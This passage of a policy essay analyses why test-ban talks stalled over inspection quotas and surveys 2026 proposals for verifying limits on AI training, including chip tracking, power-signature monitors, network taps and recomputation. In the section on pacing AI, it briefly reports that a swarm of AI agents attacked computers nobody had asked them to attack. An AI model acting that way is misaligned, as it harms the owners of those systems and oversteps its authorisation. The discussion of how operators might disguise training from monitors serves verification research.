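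The Soviet government accepted the 4.75 threshold on 19 March without specifying a number of inspections. In May the Americans wanted 21 control posts in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet delegation offered 15. The Soviet government also wanted no inspections during the first phase of building the network, which would probably take four years. The Western governments wanted inspections to begin after two years. If the powers had signed a treaty on Soviet terms in 1960, the first inspection could not have taken place before about 1964.

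### From twenty inspections to seven

Tsarapkin had offered three inspections by March 1961, when Kennedy's negotiators repeated the demand for 20. On 28 August Arthur Dean offered to drop the magnitude threshold and ban all underground tests if the Soviet Union would accept more control posts or more inspections. The Soviet Union refused and announced three days later that it would resume testing.

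The Soviet position then hardened. A Soviet draft treaty of 28 November 1961 contained no inspections, and in March 1962, at a new disarmament conference of eighteen nations in Geneva, the Soviet delegation said that each country's own monitoring from outside, which diplomats call national technical means, was enough. According to the State Department, the American and British governments replied in April that the Soviet delegation had accepted the need for inspection "for nearly three years".

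Meanwhile the United States dropped its proposed magnitude threshold, because magnitudes near the limit were hard to determine, and in August 1962 it proposed a comprehensive ban with fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 it had been asking for. The eight neutral countries at the conference suggested that an international scientific commission, rather than the rival power, should choose which events to inspect. The Western governments rejected this. They had the stronger interest in choosing the events, because a team sent to the most suspicious event is more likely to find a test than one sent to an event chosen by a committee.

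The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two sides closer. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December offering two or three inspections a year. He believed Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, that the United States might accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only figure Dean remembered mentioning was eight to ten. Kennedy had hoped Moscow would respond to this large American reduction by raising its own figure.

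The misunderstanding lasted for months. In the spring the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who had been to Moscow, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk what he had heard from a Soviet official. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Khrushchev was convinced that three inspections and three automatic stations would fully meet the American requirement. Kennedy called it "an honest misunderstanding" in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. In April the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* told the American ambassador to say, if anyone asked, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections. Khrushchev probably thought he had met the American requirement and that the Americans had then raised it. That may explain why he would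 not go above three inspections in 1963, but he had made the same offer in 1961, before any conversation between Arthur Dean and Kuznetsov could have misled him.

### Sealed automatic stations

The Soviet government hoped that unmanned seismic stations could replace both foreign staff and inspectors. Three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested such "black boxes" at a conference in London in September 1962. Kennedy pointed out that none of the Americans represented the government or was a seismologist.

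The American version was a sealed station with short-period and long-period seismometers, a clock, a way to calibrate the instruments and a recorder that could hold two or three months of data. Couriers would collect the records. The stations would add coverage and help show whether a country was falsifying data from its own stations. In January 1963 Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, gave Foster a list of 73 Soviet stations and agreed that records from all or some of them would go to an international centre.

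Kennedy objected mainly to the locations of the three stations Khrushchev had offered, which were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there could help detect small events, but to identify earthquakes the Americans wanted stations close to where they occurred, especially around Kamchatka and Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three.

Foster met Fedorenko and Tsarapkin ten times between 14 and 31 January. Foster said that three automatic stations were not enough, though he thought the two sides were closer on stations than on inspections. Richards and Zavales write that as few as seven stations might have satisfied the United States. The Soviet side stayed at three and ended the talks. By March the Americans had also come down to seven inspections, so both disputes ended with the Soviet side at three and the Americans at seven. Agreement on one would not have settled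 the other. Foster's outline linked the two, since fewer stations meant a larger area for each inspection team to search.

The sides had also not agreed on what an inspection would involve. In March Rusk complained that the Soviet Union had never answered the question "the number of what?", and the American delegate Charles Stelle told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament what his government meant by an annual quota of seven. A government could accept seven visits and still make them worthless by restricting flights or drilling.

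### What a quota could catch

A quota does not have to cover every unidentified event to deter a tester. Suppose the stations leave N unidentified events in a year and the inspectors visit n of them at random. A hidden test that the stations detect but cannot identify is one of the N, so the chance that a team visits it is n/N. The chance that it escapes is 1 − n/N. If a country carries out k such tests, the chance that inspectors visit the site of at least one is about

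1 − (1 − n/N)^k

The table applies this to the main positions. The first four rows count only events above magnitude 4.75. The last two use the upper end of Foster's private estimate of February 1963, which comes to 20 to 25 events a year that other intelligence could not explain.

| Unidentified events a year | Inspections | One test | Three tests | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 (1961 estimate) | 20 | 30% | 65% | 88% |
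| 67 (1961 estimate) | 3 | 4% | 13% | 24% |
| 15 (1962 estimate) | 7 | 47% | 85% | 98% |
| 15 (1962 estimate) | 3 | 20% | 49% | 74% |
| 25 (Foster, 1963) | 7 | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| 25 (Foster, 1963) | 3 | 12% | 32% | 54% |

Three inspections would have been nearly useless in 1961, because a country could have tested six times with a 76 per cent chance that no team visited any of the test sites. A year later, three inspections would have covered 20 to 30 per cent of the 10 to 15 events above the old threshold. The American formula of February 1960 set inspections at 30 per cent of events. For 10 to 15 events, that is 3 to 4.5 inspections a year, roughly what Khrushchev offered in December 1962.

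This calculation is made in hindsight, and neither government is known to have argued this way. Its main weakness is that the United States had dropped the 4.75 threshold by then. A comprehensive ban also covered smaller explosions, which have to be distinguished from many more small earthquakes. Foster's estimate probably includes some of these earthquakes, though its lower limit is unknown. Thirty per cent of 20 to 25 events is 6 to 7.5 inspections, which is close to the final American figure. The old rule can therefore give either three or seven inspections, depending on how small an explosion had to be detected under the treaty.

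Several other assumptions push the odds up or down:

- **Choice of events.** Inspectors would not choose at random. An event in a region without earthquakes would stand out, and Kennedy refused to confine inspections to earthquake zones for that reason.
- **Holding visits back.** Foster explained that the Americans would have to save one of three inspections until almost the end of the year in case something suspicious happened, which left two for the other months.
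- **Finding the evidence.** A visit is not a discovery. If a team found proof at half the test sites it visited, the chance of exposing a single test would fall from 20 to 10 per cent with three inspections and 15 events.
- **Tests that no station detects.** If decoupling made the signal too weak to detect, the explosion would never appear among the N events. No quota, however large, could have met the worry about big cavities.

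A Soviet leader would also have had to consider the consequences of being caught. A 20 per cent risk of exposure might deter a government that valued the treaty, but one that badly needed the test might accept that risk.

### Uncertainty and the effect of research

The Americans wanted inspections because seismic identification was uncertain. When Averell Harriman opened the final talks in Moscow in July 1963, he said that American scientists still advised that identification required inspection, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. He proposed that scientists from the two sides meet, but Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, could not get a meeting because his Soviet counterparts were supposedly out of town.

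Seismic uncertainty only partly explains the number of inspections each side proposed. The American figure fell as estimates of unidentified events fell, as a technical requirement should. But the Soviet figure went from three to none and back to two or three between 1961 and 1962, and no seismological result accounts for those changes. The surface-wave method, which might have identified most of the remaining events, became reliable too late to show whether Moscow or Washington would have compromised further.

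New research also gave each side new arguments. When the first Vela findings came out in July 1962, Dean reportedly said on arriving in Geneva that international stations in the Soviet Union might not be necessary. The State Department told him the same day that the government had not decided to abandon control posts or reduce inspections. FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported that congressional hearings in March 1963 showed a considerable advance in detection since 1961. In April the delegate of Romania, a Soviet ally, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that scientific progress had made national stations the basis of verification, and cited Western scientists, American senators and Stelle.

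At the same time, American critics could point to the findings on decoupling, alluvium and location errors. Continued testing of a monitoring system's limits will reveal weaknesses as well as improvements, and the Americans had no rule for deciding which weaknesses mattered. Still, the evidence does not show that research made agreement impossible, since the most encouraging results came before the most promising talks.

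### Secrecy

The simplest explanation for the low number of inspections the Soviet government would accept is its reluctance to let foreigners see its territory. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection "is not necessary" and that he had agreed to two or three visits only to reach a treaty. Tsarapkin said his country would not let inspectors in eight to ten times a year.

As a safeguard, Kennedy accepted any reasonable restriction on what inspectors could see on the way to a site, as long as they could confirm they were at the right place and search it freely. He recognised that an event might occur near a sensitive military base, and thought the two sides could work out an arrangement for that case.

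The difference in area was tiny. Seven inspections of about 750 square kilometres each would have covered 5,250 square kilometres a year, about one four-thousandth of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had also accepted foreign staff at permanent control posts, who would have seen more of the country over a year than a few visiting teams. These points weaken the secrecy explanation but do not rule it out, because a government can put a control post somewhere harmless and prepare for it, whereas the Americans would choose where to inspect and aircraft would fly low over the area.

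The Americans could not easily tell whether Soviet secrecy hid an intention to cheat. It may not have, since the Soviet leaders tested openly when they wanted to test in 1961.

### The Senate and the weapons laboratories

A treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and Kennedy wanted more than the minimum. On 31 January 1963, the day the talks with Fedorenko ended, Teller told Republican congressmen that the Soviet proposals amounted to an unpoliced moratorium. Representative Craig Hosmer chaired a Republican committee that attacked the administration's position. Richards and Zavales conclude that a comprehensive ban would probably have lacked the votes even if the two governments had agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow.

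Foster disagreed. In June 1963 the Evening Star's *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact* (1963) quoted him as saying that ratification would be tough, but that "we could get a treaty through the Senate". He was the official who hoped to negotiate the treaty, so he had reason to sound confident.

The Senate's 80 to 19 vote for the Limited Test Ban Treaty that September gives some evidence. With 99 senators voting, approval required 66 votes, so the treaty would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed it on condition that the government continue a vigorous underground testing programme. A comprehensive ban would have lost those endorsements, and plausibly the votes of 15 senators as well.

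This opposition helps explain why Kennedy could not simply accept three inspections. It explains less about 1960 and 1961, when no treaty came close to the Senate, and it does not explain why Moscow would not accept seven. Kennedy wrote that he wanted inspections for reasons beyond Congress's concerns.

### No agreed standard of adequacy

Neither side ever said how much risk of undetected cheating it would accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on verifying limits on AI, applies the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to this dispute. On Gallagher's account, a monitoring system's performance does not by itself determine whether it is adequate. Measurements narrow the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has costs. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Daley calls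 the figures of three and seven political judgments of this kind.

At the meeting of 16 January 1963, Fedorenko asked for specific values showing how the inspection quota would change with the number and position of the automatic stations. Foster doubted that an exact relationship existed and said that political judgments "of course came into play". He pointed out that the United States had halved its demand as technology improved, while the Soviet Union had never gone above three. Fedorenko suggested that if the Americans could halve their figure, the first one must have been untenable.

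The two sides had swapped positions since 1959, when the West wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections and the Soviet delegation said the number should follow from political considerations. The 1960 formula of 30 per cent had come closest to a standard that both could check. It tied the quota to a number that seismologists could estimate, so better science would have lowered the quota automatically. Once the Americans began to bargain over a fixed number, the Soviets took each cut as a sign that more would follow.

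The two sides also judged concessions from different starting points. The Americans compared the Soviet offer with the three inspections of 1961 and saw no concession. Tsarapkin compared it with the draft treaty of November 1961, which included no inspections, and called it a significant step forward.

Of the explanations considered here, the lack of an agreed measure of what an inspection achieved best accounts for the failure to close a gap of four inspections. Secrecy kept the Soviet figure low, and opposition in Congress stopped the American figure from falling much further. But without such a measure, neither government could show its own critics that five inspections, for example, were enough.

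### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not insist on an underground moratorium. In April 1959 Eisenhower had proposed a ban on tests in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 km, and Khrushchev had vehemently rejected it because it would have let the United States go on testing underground and in space. Harriman went to Moscow with instructions to seek a comprehensive ban but settle for a partial one. The talks began on 15 July, and the negotiators signed a text ten days later.

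The Limited Test Ban Treaty had five short articles and did not mention verification. Each country would rely on national technical means, which could detect tests in the three banned environments well enough. The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspection by leaving out underground tests, the only ones that required it.

### How governments came to accept inspections

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kt. Explosions of that size were easy to detect and identify, so the only question was how accurately seismologists could measure their yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how successive administrations judged the same measurements.

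The methods Americans used to estimate yields in 1974 had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150 kt explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kt. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this adequate because they reasoned that repeated tests above the 150 kt limit would show up and that a single undetected one would bring little military advantage. Reagan administration officials called the same uncertainty a serious defect and told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might really have been 300 kt, though the chance that a 300 kt explosion would measure 150 kt or less was under one in 40.

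Seismology had improved in the meantime, so it cannot explain the harsher verdict. Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, because the agencies that judged whether test limits could be verified also opposed further limits. Both favoured a test ban, but their example of the uncertainty factor does not depend on that view.

Soviet attitudes to access changed faster than American ones. In 1979 Moscow agreed to an American seismic station at Obninsk, but the United States then withdrew its proposal because of export controls imposed after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, install three temporary stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors into missile bases and support facilities.

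In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. The Americans wanted to show the advantages of CORRTEX, which estimates yield from how fast the spreading shock wave crushes and shortens a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. At the Nevada test CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kt, over the treaty limit, although American officials said the explosion was below it. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kt.

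The experiment put foreign scientists beside a nuclear device, which would have been hard to imagine in 1963. But both governments had accepted this intrusive inspection for a treaty that let them keep testing. CORRTEX also requires a hole drilled in advance next to an announced explosion, so it could not find a secret one. A former Reagan official wrote that some colleagues welcomed this limitation because it slowed progress towards a complete ban.

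In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismologists came from many countries. The group spent twenty years designing a worldwide exchange of seismic data and ran full-scale trials of it from 1984. Technical Working Group II had been given only a few weeks at the end of 1959 to resolve a dispute on which a treaty depended, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts did not have to judge whether a ban was verifiable enough. Its system became the seismic part of the monitoring network in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley warns that the group took two decades and relied on existing arms-control institutions.

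The 1996 treaty settled the old argument about triggers, vetoes and quotas by putting each inspection request to a vote. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it, so the suspected country cannot block a visit alone, and there is no annual limit on inspections. A team may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, somewhat more than Foster proposed in 1963. The treaty has not entered into force, so no government has yet had to admit an inspection team under it.

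## How limits on AI development could be checked in 2026

No treaty limits AI development, so no government has had to show that it complies with one. But in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to call for slower progress, and each company would be more willing to slow down if it could check that the others had too.

Most proposals concern training. To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The company then runs the model to answer users' requests, which is called serving. Training and serving can use the same chips in the same building, so an outside observer cannot easily tell which one the company is doing.

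### Who was asking

In their "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in how the government responds.

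Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the idea a programme that September. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
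2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei called the first step the key to making any commitment verifiable, and Anthropic adopted it immediately. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and did not propose a halt.

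On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not name the auditors. None of the four commitments limits how much a company may train.

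Talks with China have also avoided limits on AI development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would meet for their new dialogue by November. Before a trip to Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to avoid misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and have each side warn the other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

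### Delays, but no halt

No government had ordered or agreed to a halt by the start of December 2026. Two companies had slowed part of their own work.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that the company wants the time to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic may extend the delay in January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

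Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project, which favours a pause. In the model, the six-week delay put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, applied to every new AI model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates depend on very uncertain assumptions, but delaying one training run plausibly has little effect while other research continues.

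Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. An inspector could check that rule only by finding out which model a company's researchers were using, which is harder than checking whether a data centre is switched on.

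A few hours later OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on how far AI may surpass people, *People must remain in control of the future*. The company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and that the company did not say who would check compliance with the limits.

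Whether these checks must cover China depends on how long a slowdown has to last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. On that view, the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement and would only need to check its own companies. Lifland thinks making very capable AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, the two countries would have to verify each other's compliance.

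### Four questions for an inspector

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest account of how this could work. Their paper, issued by the RAND Corporation without formal peer review, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only large operations, those using thousands of advanced chips for several months. They separate checks on the work an operator declares from the search for work it has not declared. For a halt in training that lets existing models keep running, this comes down to four questions:

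- Where are the chips?
- Are they training a model or serving one?
- Which model are they running?
- Where some training is still allowed, did the operator train what it said it trained?

If governments agreed to switch everything off, only the first question would be hard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for a known data centre, because cutting the power at one point turns off all its chips and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. Governments would be reluctant to shut everything down because businesses and the public already depend on AI services. A realistic halt would therefore have exceptions, which raise the other questions.

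### Finding the chips

An inventory of AI chips can begin at the factory, because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to an approved data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production.

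Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that manufacturers have made 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that hold only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder could be traced too, but that about a million chips would still be missing.

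Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed four smaller ones.

The table also gives a rough calculation of how much computing a hidden site could do. It assumes that an H100 performs at most 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 per cent of that in training. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, from 10^24 to 10^27 depending on the proposal.

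| H100-equivalent chips | Power | Outside appearance | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 790 years |

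A site too small for satellites to notice would be no great danger under a limit of 10^27 operations, but under a limit of 10^25, a hidden site of 10,000 chips could be used to break the agreement in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively tried to hide it, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also expect the necessary limit to fall, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

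Members of a research group are more optimistic in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They estimate that training a model significantly beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They propose that chipmakers stop making chips that can train models and make only chips that run approved ones, some with the model's weights built into the circuits. As older chips were retired, inspectors would have less need to check whether a data centre was training models or running them. Until then, the millions of existing chips would remain a problem.

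### Telling training from serving by electric current

Training repeats the same cycle thousands of times. The chips process a batch of data, work out how each weight should change and then update the weights. Each stage draws a different amount of power, so the current rises and falls in a pattern that an instrument outside the chip can record.

Earlier researchers used labelled recordings to teach classifiers to distinguish AI training from serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95 per cent accuracy in recognising training across ten kinds of model, using measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity. Power measurements alone are not enough, because large scientific simulations, such as climate models, also keep chips busy for long periods. Two studies from 2026 reached 97 and 98 per cent, but in one of them detection fell as low as 43 per cent when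 operators disguised training in ways that were new to the classifiers.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the method. He fitted the monitor only to recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that did not resemble them, so he did not need to predict the disguises. The work went in four steps:

1. He clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of serving, idling and training on separate days.
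2. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a statistical model to the windows of serving and idling.
3. He used a separate recording of permitted work to set the threshold above which a window counted as suspicious.
4. He ran the monitor continuously and counted an alarm when three of five successive windows were suspicious.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows of hidden training. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

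These are very good results for a single chip running a model of 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. At the same false alarm rate, a verifier watching 10,000 chips would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, but nobody has shown that this works in a full data centre.

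The method also depends on an accurate reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor sounded an alarm during almost all the idle time, which a verifier would soon notice. If an operator tampers with the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. A verifier can detect some tampering by running a known training job and checking that the alarm sounds. Kimpson did not test the case where an operator adjusts the disguise in response to the monitor.

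### Recording what goes in and out

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing along a cable. Operators would not let a rival government read their customers' requests or their model's weights, so the tap has to produce evidence without revealing the data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one that works as follows:

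1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the device, which rewrites or randomises the parts of each message where an operator could hide extra information, including its exact timing.
2. The device calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hash to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that nothing else has leaked out.
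4. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching originals to a secure computing facility, which checks them without showing them to the verifier.

Neither side needs to trust a processor that the other supplied. This is useful because specialists have found no single reliable way to prove that a chip contains no hidden changes.

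The device makes it hard for an operator to get a secretly trained model out of the building unrecorded, but it does not prevent the training itself. It also works only if the building has no other cable or radio link, which inspectors or cameras would have to confirm. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not yet built it. They think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. Taps on the cables between the chips could catch secret training more directly, but Baker and colleagues consider both the taps and the analysis of what they record unsolved problems.

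### Recomputing a sample

The hashes are useful because a verifier can repeat the work behind them. To check which model is being served, the secure facility runs some recorded requests through the declared model and compares its answers with those the operator sent. So that training can be checked, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals. The verifier picks two saved versions, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and sees whether the result matches the second.

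The verifier need not repeat everything. Suppose an operator divides a training run into 100,000 segments and 300 of them are false. The verifier recomputes 1 per cent of the segments, chosen at random after the operator has handed over the hashes. By the same reasoning as for a quota of inspections, the chance that all 300 escape is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

and the verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 30 segments are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the verifier would have to recompute about a tenth of the run to get back to 95 per cent.

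If a declared run used 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days, recomputing 1 per cent of it would occupy 1,000 similar chips for the same period. The 300 false segments would account for 30,000 chip-days, enough for about 10^24 operations, the strictest limit in the proposals mentioned above. So a modest secure facility has a good chance of noticing if an operator diverts enough of a run this size to break even that limit.

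This assumes that the facility recognises every false segment it repeats. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because the order of the operations varies and each operation rounds its result. The comparison therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an operator might hide something within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data designed to pass a partial recomputation.

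Sampling cannot reveal work the operator never declared. To detect such work, Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to estimate the data centre's total computing, then check whether the declared work accounts for it all.

An accurate declaration may still describe forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a company could do prohibited research on a small secret cluster, then use the results on its large monitored one. It proposes reviewing the code, algorithms and data of monitored training runs for methods that are new and relevant to advanced AI. Software could do much of this review without exposing the company's secrets, though operators might disguise the work to avoid detection.

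### Wiping memory and questioning the chip

A data centre's memory may still hold a half-trained model when a halt begins. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier sends a machine enough random data to fill its memory, and the operator loads it, overwriting everything else. The verifier then asks for a fingerprint of the data, calculated with a key that the operator did not have in advance. A machine that had kept anything else would not have room for all the data, so it could not calculate the right fingerprint in time. The operator would then load only an approved model. The proof covers only the memory that the verifier knows about. Amodo is working on memory wipes, but they are still in development.

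Hardware attestation gets the evidence from the chip itself. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. At startup, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with the key. A verifier with the manufacturer's matching public key can confirm that a genuine chip is running that software.

Attestation is the most widely deployed of the technical methods because companies already use some versions of it to protect their data on cloud providers' computers. That is a much easier task than checking on a hostile government. Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually check an operator's claims with less room for error than any other method, but they see severe security problems at present, and older chips might need replacing. A signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust an American chipmaker,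 or an American inspector a Chinese one.

### Inspectors, insiders and test racks

Baker and colleagues add three ways to get information from people: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these with little preparation because they need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. Secrets are hard to keep in a programme with thousands of staff, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that a small site employs few people and leaves fewer traces. Whistleblowers are therefore least likely to help at the sites that satellites also miss.

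Embedded evaluators are further along in practice than the other methods proposed for pacing AI. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. They can see which models a company's staff use and whether a supposedly delayed training run has started, which a power meter could not show. Anthropic admits them voluntarily, however, and a government would have to require their presence before they could serve as inspectors for an agreement.

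The technical methods are reaching their first pilots. Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of H200 chips. The system uses network taps and a technique called DiFR, which compares a model's output with a recomputed copy and allows for small differences between runs. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson measured. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers in a research cluster where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, so its results may be more informative than a demonstration by the builders. Neither project yet tests the methods in a working commercial data centre.

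In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues examine verification methods that the two countries could develop together. They divide the options into oversight by people, proofs about particular claims, and checks on infrastructure, and say that all of them need more research and testing. They also want AI companies and public authorities to help work out which arrangements both sides would accept.

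Figures for spending and staff are scarce. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of a few months' work covers one demonstration device. Baker and colleagues list funding among the open problems and suggest it could come from philanthropists, government AI safety institutes or DARPA, which ran Project Vela when it was called ARPA.

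## What the moratorium suggests about verification research during an AI halt

Engineers who build verification tools for AI already cite the test ban to argue for their work. Amodo names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as its inspiration. In the Center for Humane Technology's August 2026 interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, credits seismic monitoring with making a ban on underground tests possible.

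Better seismic monitoring did not quickly lead to a comprehensive test ban. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a ban on explosions above magnitude 4.75. In 1982, Sykes wrote in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, a Scientific American article, that seismic networks could monitor a total ban with high reliability, even against extreme efforts at evasion. Governments did not agree on the treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force. There is better evidence that Vela, the Defense Department's research program, helped prepare for the later talks. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification*, a conference abstract, credits the department's research with providing the technical basis for every American test-ban negotiation. That is a good reason to fund research early, but not a reason to expect a treaty before a halt ends.

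Other writers doubt that there will be an AI treaty to verify. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that AI has so many uses that cheating would be hard to detect, and that great powers will resist limits on a technology whose military value is uncertain. It recommends voluntary steps instead, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If they are right, verification research would for now mainly serve companies that want to check on one another.

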